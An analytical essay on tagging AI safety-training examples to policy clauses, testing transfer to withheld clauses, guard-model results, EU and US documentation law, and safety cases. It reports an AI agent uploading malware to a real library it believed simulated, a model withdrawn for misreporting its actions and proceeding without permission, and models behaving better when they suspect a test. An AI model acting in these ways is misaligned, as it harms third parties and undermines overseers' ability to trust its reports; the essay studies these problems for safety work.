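x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + D·w(t)

Here *u* is the controller's action and *w* is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. A task is a matrix *Q* that sets how much each kind of deviation costs, and *R* sets the cost of acting. K_unsafe(*Q*) is the best controller if disturbances are random and average out to zero, and K_safe(*Q*) is the best one against the worst possible disturbances. Under certain conditions, the Lipschitz constants (Lip) satisfy

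Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ ÷ [‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe)

where ‖·‖ is the size of a matrix and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the matrices line up. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the multiplier is 1 ÷ (6‖A‖). With ‖A‖ = 0.05, the safe controller is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task as the unsafe one.

The guarantee is narrow. With the same values, the multiplier drops below 1 once ‖A‖ passes one-sixth, and the theorem stops applying at about 0.26. When ‖A‖ is this small, almost none of the system's state carries over to the next step, which is a poor description of a customer-service agent. In the researchers' simulations, the safe controller was more sensitive in every case tested, including cases outside the theorem, so the simulations are better evidence for the claim. They are also limited, because the student was tiny and learned only by imitation, and the error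 measures its distance from the teacher, not how many rules it broke.

This study's results may differ from OpenAI's because of what the models saw in training. The small student saw only the task, the web pages and the commands, so it had to infer the safety requirements from the teacher's clicks. OpenAI's models learned the text of the rules and practiced reasoning from it. If that explains the difference, two examples with the same clause tag could differ greatly in how far the trained behavior extends, depending on whether the model sees the rule or only an action that complies with it. Nobody seems to have tested this clause by clause, but it would be easy to add a field to the tag for whether the model saw the rule.

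### Withholding categories before anyone writes the data

To find out how far training extends beyond the covered clauses, a developer has to leave some clauses uncovered on purpose. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this in *ADAGUARD* with a guard model at the American bank Capital One. The guard reads a user's message and a list of policies supplied with it, and decides whether the message violates each policy. A bank can therefore change its policies without retraining the guard, if the guard can apply policies that weren't in its training data.

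The team started with 130 categories of harm from public safety datasets. Before writing any policies, they set aside 20 categories and removed every message and policy that belonged to them. A language model then wrote policy descriptions for the remaining categories and paired them with messages for training. Removing the withheld categories first matters because a developer who filters at the end has to recognize every example that touches a withheld clause, and will probably miss some.

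The held-out test has 12,291 entries, each pairing a message with an average of 6.6 policies. The table shows F1 scores for deciding whether a message violates any of its policies, alongside the average over five standard benchmarks.

| Model | Held-out policies | Standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard, 8 billion parameters, with reasoning | 79.4 | 84.8 |
| SafeGuard, 20 billion, low reasoning effort | 86.7 | 91.2 |
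| Gemma 4, 26 billion, not trained as a guard | 88.8 | 90.6 |
| AdaGuard, without reasoning | 86.6 | 89.8 |
| AdaGuard, choosing when to reason | 88.2 | 90.8 |

AdaGuard's score of 88.2 is good for a small model and only 2.6 points below its average on the standard benchmarks. But a guard can correctly flag a message while citing a policy that the message doesn't violate. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues scored each policy separately, AdaGuard reached 80.1, and this is the score a developer needs to judge performance on individual clauses.

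Before any of this training, the same model scored 74.8 on the separate policies, so training added 5.3 of its final 80.1 points. A second model, Nemotron Nano, rose from 26.8 to 64.5. Most of the remaining errors are on difficult cases, where AdaGuard scored 63.5, compared with 90.0 on easy ones.

The design is a good model to follow, but three later choices weaken the claim that the held-out policies were new to the guard.

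- The team sorted the 130 category names into 20 families by similarity and withheld one name at random from each. The other members of each family could stay in the training data. The test therefore measures transfer to a clause whose close relatives have examples, which is easier than transfer to a new area of policy.
- Many of the test messages belonged to none of the 20 withheld categories, so the team wrote additional policies to fit them and had a language model regroup everything under 15 broader headings. Two of these are "Violence & Physical Harm" and "Self-Harm & Suicide", but none of the 20 original names mentions either subject. The paper reports no exact overlap between the 15 headings and the training categories, which is what one would expect from newly written headings. The guard may well have trained on policies about violence.
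- The same process made the training data and the test. In the samples that a person checked, either Gemma-4-31B wrote the verdicts and GPT-OSS-120B evaluated them, or the reverse. GPT-OSS-120B also scored the guard's reasoning during reinforcement learning, and the guard itself began as a smaller Gemma model.

The last point might also help explain why another Gemma model has the best score in the table, since related models may agree with each other's verdicts. However, Kazemi Rad and colleagues had a person review 82 of the Gemma verdicts and their reasoning, and that person agreed with the evaluator 92.7% of the time about whether the verdict was correct. They name testing on policies from real deployments as the next step.

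It is difficult to hold out policies with new wording for validation. The team tried to use a similarity measure to keep the training and validation policies in each category differently worded, but gave up because policies in the same category were too alike. About 20% of the policies and 30% of the messages appear in both sets, so a high validation score partly reflects memorization.

### When the tests share the training data's blind spots

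Tests generated from the same clause list as the training examples are easy to tag, but they share any mistakes in the list. If the software that split the policy missed a clause, that clause has no training examples and no tests, so the agent can break it and still get a perfect score on every test. If the software misread a clause, the agent is trained on the wrong rule and scored as correct for following it. With the misread airline baggage rule, for instance, the test would count turning away a paying customer as correct.

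Using the same language model to generate training examples and tests causes subtler problems. If the model writes every refund dispute as a polite exchange of messages, neither set will include a customer who pastes in a forged approval.

Abichandani and colleagues provide some direct evidence of how well training carries over to tasks it did not cover. They trained tool-using agents on tasks generated by their system, then tested them on 10 to 15 human-written tasks per benchmark. Average progress on those tasks improved for all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. In the airline domain, the gains ranged from 0.01 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human-written tasks are a much better test than more generated ones, but with so few of them, a gain of 0.01 is too small to show improvement.

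Automatic scoring of the generated tasks was less dependable. People reviewed 20 runs that the system had marked as successful, and only 10 were correct. The others involved errors in the checks, missing details in the task, or mistakes by the judge model. The researchers also used varying numbers of generated tasks to improve the agent's instructions and tools, but better results on the generated validation tasks didn't consistently carry over to the human-written ones.

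They also found that examples covering more clauses at once can teach less. Training a small model on tasks that each challenged one rule raised its best-of-eight progress from 0.35 to 0.67. Progress was 0.24 with two rules per task and 0.38 with three. In a coverage matrix, the two-rule tasks would fill twice as many cells as the one-rule tasks. A slightly larger model barely changed under any of these conditions, so the effect may be limited to weak models.

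Benchmarks from other teams can also reveal a decline that doesn't appear in a developer's own data. After reinforcement learning, Jiang and colleagues' guard chose the right policy more often on their own data, and its scores rose on five of six outside benchmarks. On the sixth, OpenAgentSafety, its score for detecting unsafe behavior fell from 72.2 to 62.8. The average over all six still rose from 87.0 to 88.2, so the decline is visible only in the individual benchmark scores.

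A developer could avoid most of these problems with a test designed in this order:

1. Before anyone writes an example, choose some clauses at random to withhold, along with at least one whole family of related clauses, and record the choice.
2. Give the original policy, without the clause list or the training examples, to people outside the training team, and have them write the tests. If they use a language model, it should come from a different developer than the one that generated the training data.
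3. Set some tests in places that the training never used. If every training task for clause 4.2 involved the payment tool, the testers should include gift cards, several requests in a row, and a customer who writes in Portuguese.
4. Pair each test of a violation with a permitted request that closely resembles it.
5. Run the same tests on the model before safety training, on the model trained without the withheld clauses, and on a model trained with everything.

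The three results in the last step give a measure of how much the training carried over:

transfer share = (violations before training − violations with clauses withheld) ÷ (violations before training − violations with full training)

Suppose the shop's agent breaks the withheld clauses in 50% of tests before safety training, 20% after training without those clauses, and 10% after full training. The partial training reduces violations by 30 percentage points and the full training by 40, so the transfer share is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. The same calculation gives 60% to 78% for Del Pinal and colleagues' harassment-only models. The measure is useless if full training hardly helps, because the denominator is close to zero.

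Once the developer knows how far the training carries over, it can write the missing examples and train the version it releases on the full set. The experiment still helps with later clauses, because policy staff will keep adding rules faster than anyone can write examples for them.

A model may recognize even a carefully independent test as a test, a problem Schoen and colleagues ran into. Testers can reduce this problem by closely copying real tasks and tools, and by reading the model's reasoning for signs that it has noticed.

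### The agent that thought the internet was simulated

Anthropic's Mythos 5 far exceeded its authority when it uploaded malware to a real software library that it mistook for a simulated one. What would a coverage matrix have shown the day before?

Anthropic hasn't published clause-level counts, so outsiders can only work through the possibilities. If the row for the relevant hard constraint held only chat refusals, the matrix would have shown a zero for agent tasks, a warning that someone could have acted on. If the row also held plenty of agent tasks in which the model had real tools and declined to release harmful code, the matrix would have been falsely reassuring.

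The second possibility is more worrying, because more examples of the same kind might not have helped. The model seems to have had a rule against attacking real systems but was mistaken about whether this system was real. Security training commonly uses practice networks where attacking the target is the assigned task, and a careful developer would file such tasks as permitted cases. Including them would improve the matrix, since every prohibition ought to have permitted cases beside it. But it would also teach the model that an attack is acceptable when the target is simulated, so its safety would then depend on telling a simulation from a real system.

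A matrix could have a column for tasks in which the evidence about the environment is mixed and the model should stop and ask, but probably no one would have thought of it in advance. People usually propose columns for tools, languages and types of user, which describe the situation itself, whereas the problem in this case came from the model's belief about the situation.

The incident also makes the results on evaluation awareness harder to interpret. In the anti-scheming study, models that thought they were in a test behaved better, but Mythos 5 thought it was in a simulation and did something it presumably wouldn't have done on a network it knew to be real. A developer therefore can't assume that test results err in one particular direction. It would have to run the same task with the model believing the setting is real and with the model believing it is simulated, then compare what the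 agent does. For a task like uploading malware, that means building an imitation of the internet that the model believes is real.

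## What laws and audit standards ask developers to record about training data

An investigator who wanted to know why Mythos 5 uploaded the malware would need the power to demand training records from Anthropic, and Anthropic would need to have kept records that connect its training examples to the constraint. The European Commission has had the power to demand training records from makers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. But European law doesn't require developers to keep records that connect examples to individual clauses, and California's disclosure law requires even less detail.

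The EU AI Act places most of its data duties on providers, its term for companies that develop an AI system or model and put it on the market. The strictest data rules apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as identifying people remotely or recognizing their emotions, and AI safety components in regulated products. Separate rules apply to models that can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

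### High-risk systems

The main data rule, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, currently lists eight matters that a provider's data management must cover, including design choices, labeling, and assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. The eighth, which is the most relevant to a coverage matrix, requires the provider to identify "data gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance with this Regulation" and work out how to address them.

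A coverage matrix shows gaps in training data, but most of its empty cells wouldn't count under this rule. Suppose a company sells insurers a system that estimates from callers' voices whether they are distressed. The Act requires human oversight of such a system, so if the training data contain no examples of the system passing an uncertain case to a person, that gap could prevent compliance. The data might also contain no examples of greeting callers by name, which the company's style guide requires, but that gap has nothing to do with the Act.

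A matrix for Article 10 would therefore take its rows from the Act and be short. Datla and colleagues' software marked none of the rules in Articles 8 to 15 as testable from a system's inputs and outputs.

The article also requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the system's purpose. The data must reflect the setting where people will use the system, including its geography. Extra columns for region or language in a coverage matrix would help more than rows for clauses in checking this. A provider can meet these requirements with a combination of datasets, so someone has to review the datasets together, which a matrix makes easier.

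Article 10 also shows why a tag needs to record the version of the text. Its fifth paragraph used to set the conditions for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, including the two documentation duties that Datla and colleagues' software had merged. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted that paragraph and put the legal basis for such processing in a new Article 4a. By August, a matrix from June with a row for Article 10(5)(a) would have referred to a deleted paragraph.

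Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation, and *Annex IV* sets out its contents. For training data, the annex requires datasheets with a general description of the datasets, where they came from, and how the provider obtained, selected and labeled them. For tests, it requires the logs and every report, dated and signed by the people responsible. A provider could therefore satisfy the annex with a few pages about a million training examples, but it would need logs and signed reports for each test. DO-178C, which aviation regulators accept as one route to approval, calls for links from requirements to both code and tests.

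The annex also requires providers to give their reasons for key design choices and describe any trade-offs they made to comply with the Act. Clause tags could support that explanation because they record what each example was for.

The European Commission's *Article 17* requires providers to have a quality management system with written procedures for labeling, filtering, storing and retaining data, for keeping records, and for assigning responsibility to managers and staff. A company that used clause tags would include its tagging rules in these procedures, such as who may assign a tag and who reviews it. The effort must be proportionate to the company's size. A bank can meet most of the article by following the governance rules in financial services law, so the lender from the earlier example might not need a separate AI procedure for its data.

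None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus moved the start to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by its start date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless. It isn't clear whether a new round of safety training would count as a significant design change. If it doesn't, a provider that launches in November 2027 could retrain its system for years without documenting the data under Article 10.

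### General-purpose models

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Under *Article 53* (European Commission), providers must keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results. They must give this documentation to regulators on request, but they only have to publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models don't need the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for possible large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

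The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how to meet the documentation duty. Oliver and Bommasani (2025) led the working group on its transparency chapter. Companies that sign the code agree to document a fixed list of items and to keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. They also agree to protect the records from unintended changes and to retain them as evidence of compliance.

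The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* lists what developers record about training data, in broad fields. The developer ticks boxes for where the data came from, such as web crawling, user data or synthetic data. It then describes the scope and main characteristics of the data, how it obtained, selected and cleaned the data, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and bias. The recommended lengths total 1,400 words for these descriptions and another 600 for the training process and the reasons for key design choices.

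The form allows a total of 2,000 words to describe all training data, from pretraining to safety examples. If a company with 90 trainable clauses used all 2,000 words to cover them, each clause would get about 22 words. The form has a field for a link to the acceptable use policy, but no field that connects the policy to the data.

The count of data points is even less informative about safety training. Developers report the size of their training data to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to at least two significant figures. The form's example is 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), a size that a developer could round to the nearest trillion. A set of 100,000 safety examples with 1,000 tokens each would contain 100 million tokens, one ten-thousandth of that rounding step, so deleting the whole set would almost certainly leave the entry unchanged.

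Under the code, the AI Office can also ask for any information beyond the form that it needs for its work, as long as it states the legal basis and purpose. Presumably it could ask for a coverage matrix if the company had one, and it would have to keep the contents confidential.

The office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It also opened a secure channel for people who work with providers to report violations. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies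 with turnover above €500 million.

These powers give developers a reason to avoid making a matrix, because a company that has one may have to hand it over even if it shows, say, no agent tasks for the company's rule on malware. The Commission could remove that incentive by requiring a matrix from every developer. Article 53 lets it amend the annexes that list the required documentation to reflect changes in technology, and an amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months.

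The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the public summary, by contrast, mainly helps people, including copyright holders, exercise their rights. In it, the provider names its web crawlers, gives the period of collection, lists the top 10% of the domains it scraped and states whether it trained on user data. If the provider trains the model further on new data, it has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A clause matrix would provide none of this information, but providers may add information voluntarily, so a company could publish its matrix counts there.

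The text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55* also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, document adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), mitigate systemic risks and protect the model from attack. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Article 55 doesn't mention training data, but tags could help with the incident reports. After a case like the malware upload, the developer could list the examples it had for the constraint and describe the new ones it planned to add. The code covers the extra documentation for these models in a separate chapter on safety and security.

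### A ban that mentions refusal training

The ban that the Omnibus added to Article 5 is more closely related to safety training examples than any of these provisions. From December 2, 2026, companies may not supply AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual sexual images of real people. The ban also covers a system built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

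An introductory passage of the regulation lists "refusal training" among the possible safeguards, along with data cleaning and output filters. It also describes several cases that the ban on intimate images leaves out:

- an anatomical simulation for medical use, if the person depicted has consented;
- artistic work that doesn't realistically depict an identifiable person;
- an edit to an existing intimate image that changes only the background.

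These are permitted near-misses, and a provider could give each its own row, beside rows for the conduct that the ban covers.

For child sexual abuse material, as for nerve agents, the developer should leave the cell for preference pairs empty on purpose, because the worse answer would itself be illegal.

Providers also have to correct misuse that they observe or hear about, including ways of getting around the safeguards. A tag could record the report that prompted a new batch of refusals, so the provider could show which reports led to a change in training and when. The provider would still need test results, because under the regulation safeguards are adequate only if they are in line with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output.

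### Standards and the presumption of conformity

A company that follows certain European standards gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators start by assuming that it complies with the law. According to Springlex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), the EU must have published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, and the presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers.

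Providers can rely on the code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but under the code's own terms, adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that follows neither the code nor a standard has to show the Commission another adequate means of complying. A well-kept clause matrix might help, because that provider has to assemble its own evidence.

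The first draft standard for the AI Act to reach public consultation was prEN 18286, on quality management, dated October 30, 2025. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, from the international law firm CMS, explains that the draft turns Article 17 into controls that a company can implement and audit. The German technology association VDE notes that the draft also requires data governance processes and change management. The controls concern how a company works, so a provider could probably satisfy them with good procedures and no clause tags.

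The draft provides no presumption of conformity until the standards bodies adopt it and the Official Journal cites it. In July 2026, the Omnibus still listed the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

IBM Research certified its model development under ISO/IEC 42001, which isn't a European harmonised standard, so a certificate doesn't bring a presumption of conformity. Certification can still affect what companies record, since IBM's auditors required version tracking. VDE recommends the standard as practical guidance, together with ISO/IEC 5259 on data quality and ISO/IEC 8183 on the data life cycle.

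The same VDE guidance describes Annex IV as requiring "versioning and traceability across the data lifecycle". The annex requires the versions of the system and its software, but it doesn't mention versions of the data or use the word "traceability". Companies that follow such advice may end up with better records than the law requires.

### The United States

California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) is the main American disclosure law for training data. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data in twelve categories, according to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026). The categories include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned or filtered the data, whether it contains copyrighted or private material, and whether any of it is synthetic. xAI argued that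 the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk, took effect on January 1, 2026. A developer could satisfy its main duties without describing its training data. If the developer's safety framework makes promises about the model's behavior, a coverage matrix would help by showing whether anyone wrote training examples to support them.

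New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Annual audits under Illinois's SB 315 begin in 2028. They could affect training records more than a disclosure rule would if auditors ask for the files behind a developer's claims. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so nobody can use it to demand records.

### Where a clause matrix would help

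The table compares the duties. The last column gives my judgment of how much of the required record a clause-level coverage matrix and its tags would supply.

| Duty | Record asked for | Applies from | Would a clause matrix answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Data management, including labeling, assumptions and gaps | December 2027 or August 2028 | In part: gaps in trainable clauses that come from the Act |
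| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Datasheets, reasons for design choices, signed test reports | December 2027 or August 2028 | In part: what the safety examples are for |
| AI Act, Article 17 | Written procedures for data and records | December 2027 or August 2028 | In part: as an output of those procedures |
| AI Act, Article 53, and the code's form | Training process, data sources and selection, design reasons | August 2025 | In part: how the developer chose its safety examples |
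| AI Act, Article 53, public summary | Data sources, crawlers and domains | August 2025 | Not at all |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports | August 2025 | In part: training as a mitigation or a correction |
| AI Act, Article 5, ban on sexual images | No set record, but safeguards that demonstrably work | December 2026 | In part: the refusal training, without its results |
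| California, AB 2013 | Public summary in twelve categories | January 2026 | In small part: which safety examples are synthetic |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework and model reports | January 2026 | In part: promises about the model's behavior |
| Draft prEN 18286 | Auditable quality controls | Once adopted, voluntary | In part: as an output of the data procedures |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Evidence of managed AI processes | Voluntary | In part: versions, if the tags record them |

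A coverage matrix wouldn't fully satisfy any of these duties, mainly because it covers only safety training, while the duties concern all the data or the whole system. None of the eleven calls for a link from a rule to a training example.

### Records of what and records of why

Orr argues that knowing what is in a training set isn't enough to hold its makers to account, because a list of contents doesn't explain why a company included something or how anyone could object. Lawmakers tend to assume that it is enough. Clause tags might help more with the question of why something was included, which most disclosure rules ignore.

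His example is the web crawlers that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each run. The public doesn't know how these companies decide which pages to collect first. Research on crawlers has found that such decisions can favor older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. The EU's list of the top 10% of domains would show the outcome of those decisions but not the rule behind them.

Orr also argues that documentation can make the problem worse. Developers improvise and change their minds as they build datasets, then describe the process as a neat sequence of steps, so readers can't tell that other choices were possible. He calls the disclosures so far "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek. OpenAI's, for instance, lists broad sources such as public internet data and licensed datasets, but a copyright holder can't tell from it whether their work is among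 them.

I find this convincing for the public summaries. It applies less to the documents that European regulators can request, because developers are asked to give reasons under both Annex IV and the code's form. But the form's recommended length for explaining the design choices of an entire model is 200 words, and the public never sees the explanation.

Clause tags would expose one kind of decision well, the purpose of each safety example, because the writer would record it when writing the example, before anyone could revise the explanation. The shop's sixty refusals to discuss competitors' prices would have no clause beside them, so the shop would have to explain or delete them. A coverage matrix entry noting that a cell was left empty on purpose, who decided this and why, is also the sort of record Orr wants.

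Tags added afterwards are open to his objection. Jiang and colleagues generated their trajectories first and then wrote policies to fit them, so anyone who saw only the finished dataset might think the rules came first. Readers could avoid this mistake by checking the "assigned by" field if it also recorded the date.

Even good tags don't explain why the company wrote a clause or why it has forty examples and not four hundred, and they leave out rejected examples. Mazza and Levi's generator rewrote a difficult dialogue about combined bets after two judge models disagreed, and a tag on the final version would not show that a harder one had existed. Keeping the discarded drafts with the judges' verdicts would take little storage and would show when the difficult case was lost.

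Tags also cover only a small part of the data that concerns Orr. A novelist could not learn from the provenance tags on refund examples whether a model was trained on her books. The company has no clause to cite for its choices about whose writing goes into pretraining, unless it has a written policy on what it collects.

Orr is more concerned with whether people outside the company can contest its decisions, and tags in a private database won't help them do that. The lender that trained its assistant not to exploit vulnerable customers could publish how it split that ban into smaller clauses, its reasons for the split, and the number of examples for each clause. A debt charity could then see that every example involved a false deadline and ask why none involved hidden fees.

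## Whether a full matrix shows that a model complies

Suppose the lender answers the debt charity by writing the missing examples and publishing a matrix with no empty cells. Every kind of victim and every kind of pressure now has at least twenty valid examples, with permitted near-misses beside them. The lender's lawyers would like to tell a regulator that the assistant therefore obeys the ban on exploiting vulnerable people. That conclusion depends on six premises:

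1. The list of clauses is complete and correct.
2. The tags on the examples are right.
3. The tagged examples are the ones the model trained on.
4. Training on them produced the behavior.
5. The behavior holds when customers use the assistant.
6. Behaving that way meets the legal duty.

If each of the six premises in the lender's argument had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be 53%. The chance that the assistant complies could be much higher, because it may treat customers well for reasons unrelated to the tagged examples.

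### Software that follows a bad requirement

The best evidence for the first premise is a comparison of the clause list with the original text by someone who didn't write the list. This would catch a missing rule or a misread one, like the airline's baggage allowance, but not a rule that was a mistake from the start.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a rule of that kind. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the tail to bring the nose down when a sensor reported too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but the software used only one at a time. In October 2018, a false reading on Lion Air flight 610 made the software push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines crash that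 followed another false reading killed 157 people in March 2019.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that relying on a single sensor had met all the certification requirements. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct a malfunction. The assumption was consistent with industry guidance, but it was wrong. In 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that Boeing had allowed four seconds for a pilot to respond, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012.

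Every trace link could have been valid. The requirement was to read one sensor, the code read one sensor, and a test written from the requirement would have confirmed that a high reading brought the nose down. The lender could make a similar mistake by writing a clause that tells the assistant to treat customers as vulnerable once they mention losing a job. The assistant might follow that clause in every conversation and still pressure a recent widow into taking a loan, because she never mentioned losing a job.

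The lender wants to claim that the assistant obeys the law, so a mistake in the policy undermines the argument. If the lender claimed only that the assistant follows company policy, a defender of the matrix could fairly reply that it only records whether the developer taught its rules, and that judging the rules is a job for lawyers and safety assessors.

Good trace records might still have helped Boeing. During development, Boeing increased the maximum distance MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers didn't know about the change. A link from the safety assessment to a numbered version of the requirement might have alerted them.

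### Wrong tags and forged records

A reviewer can check the tags by reading a random sample of examples with the tags hidden and assigning clauses again. If 5% of the tags are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong tag. This tests the dataset as a whole, but testing each of 90 trainable clauses as thoroughly would mean reading 5,400 examples, which takes 180 hours at two minutes each.

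People often disagree about whether a given act breaks a rule, so there may be no right answer to check against. This is a serious problem for a clause like "do not exploit vulnerable people", but it hardly affects the shop's $200 refund limit. A developer could therefore report how often reviewers agreed on each clause.

A dishonest developer could fill a coverage matrix with correctly tagged examples that it never trained on. The night before an inspection, for instance, it could have a model write twenty good examples for every empty clause. Nobody could detect the deception by reading the examples, because nothing is wrong with them. An honest developer could also end up with a misleading matrix if an engineer dropped a batch of files before the training run and forgot to update it.

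The third premise therefore needs a record that ties the files to the training run. One way to make it is to have the training software log a hash of every file it reads. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. If the developer also sends the hashes to an outside party before training, it can't swap the files later without causing a mismatch.

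The developer still controls the logging software and could log files that it never used in training. An assessor with access to the model can look for this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the tagged examples and to new examples from the same generator. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it trained on than to similar text it hasn't seen. The difference may be too small to detect for one example, but it could be visible across several hundred.

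### From training to lawful behavior

To test the fourth premise, the lender could retrain the model without the tagged examples and see whether it treats customers worse. Retraining is expensive, so a developer might save it for serious cases. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training its most advanced models call for experiments of this kind after severe incidents.

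The matrix is evidence of good behavior only to the extent that the examples produce that behavior. If the assistant treats customers properly now, a regulator has little reason to care whether the examples or pretraining caused it, but in that case the evidence of compliance is the test results.

Evidence for the fifth premise has to come from real use, or from realistic tests by people outside the training team. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes giving some of its staff a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations and added monitoring before letting staff use the model again.

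Good behavior in one version doesn't guarantee it in the next, either. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes an interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems gives those reasons. No test can rule out that the assistant will behave differently in next month's conversations, but the lender can keep monitoring it and be ready to withdraw it.

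The sixth premise is a legal claim, so the evidence for it would be a lawyer's analysis or, better, a ruling. Suppose the assistant avoids exploiting vulnerable customers by refusing to deal with anyone who mentions an illness. It would never break the ban on exploitation, but the lender might be discriminating against disabled people. The lender also has duties that no assistant can carry out, such as keeping records. The lender can meet this objection by limiting its claim to the clauses it names.

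### Two developers

The lender's argument treats two conclusions as one, that the developer followed a process and that the model behaves lawfully. Two invented companies show how one can be true without the other.

Marlow and Finch both sell customer service agents to online shops, under the same policy with 90 trainable clauses. Marlow has an accurate, complete matrix, with at least twenty valid examples for every clause. Finch bought its training data from a contractor, and the data has no tags. Independent testers give each agent 300 requests for refunds above the limit.

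| Question | Marlow | Finch |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company train on examples for every clause? | Yes | Nobody knows |
| How often did the agent get approval first? | 264 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| Did the company follow a documented process? | Yes | It has no evidence of one |
| Does the agent follow the refund rule? | No, it fails 12% of the time | Probably, on requests like the ones in the test |

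Marlow would be in a much better position under a law that required a quality system with written procedures than under one that required safeguards that demonstrably work, where its matrix wouldn't excuse 36 unapproved refunds.

Even with Finch's perfect score of 300 successes, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. If the agent handles 20,000 large refunds a year, as many as 200 could go out without approval. The test also covered only one of the 90 clauses.

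A shop that needs an agent today should choose Finch. But if the policy team lowers the approval limit to $100 next year, Marlow can pull up every example tagged with that clause and correct them in an afternoon, while Finch has to search its data or go back to the contractor. Marlow's staff also know from the matrix that the clause has plenty of examples, so they can look for other causes of failures, such as a grader that rewards fast refunds.

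### Where a matrix fits in a safety case

Neither company has put all its evidence together. Safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases to do this, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counts training and fine-tuning as development.

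A safety case starts with a main claim, for example, that the shop will almost never pay a large refund without approval. Narrower claims support it, and each needs evidence.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The payment system rejects large refunds that lack a supervisor's code | Tests of the payment system |
| The agent asks for approval without prompting | Independent tests of the agent |
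| Staff would notice a failure and stop it | Monitoring logs and practice drills |
| The agent's training covered the rule | The row for clause 4.2, with hashes of the files |

The matrix supports only the last claim. The main claim would be almost as well supported if the shop left the matrix out, because most of its support comes from the payment system. An empty cell would be more informative than a filled one. If the row showed no agent tasks, a reviewer would have a reason to distrust the second claim and ask for harder tests.

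OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigor of those used in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage.

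The guidelines organize the technical argument around alignment training, containment and monitoring. A coverage matrix would belong with alignment training, where OpenAI recommends that both people and AI agents review the datasets. The reviews that Bu describes are for finding faulty tasks, such as ones where a model can get a high score by cheating. A matrix would also show which rules have no tasks.

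The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. A safety case within those limits would provide little evidence about the fifth premise.

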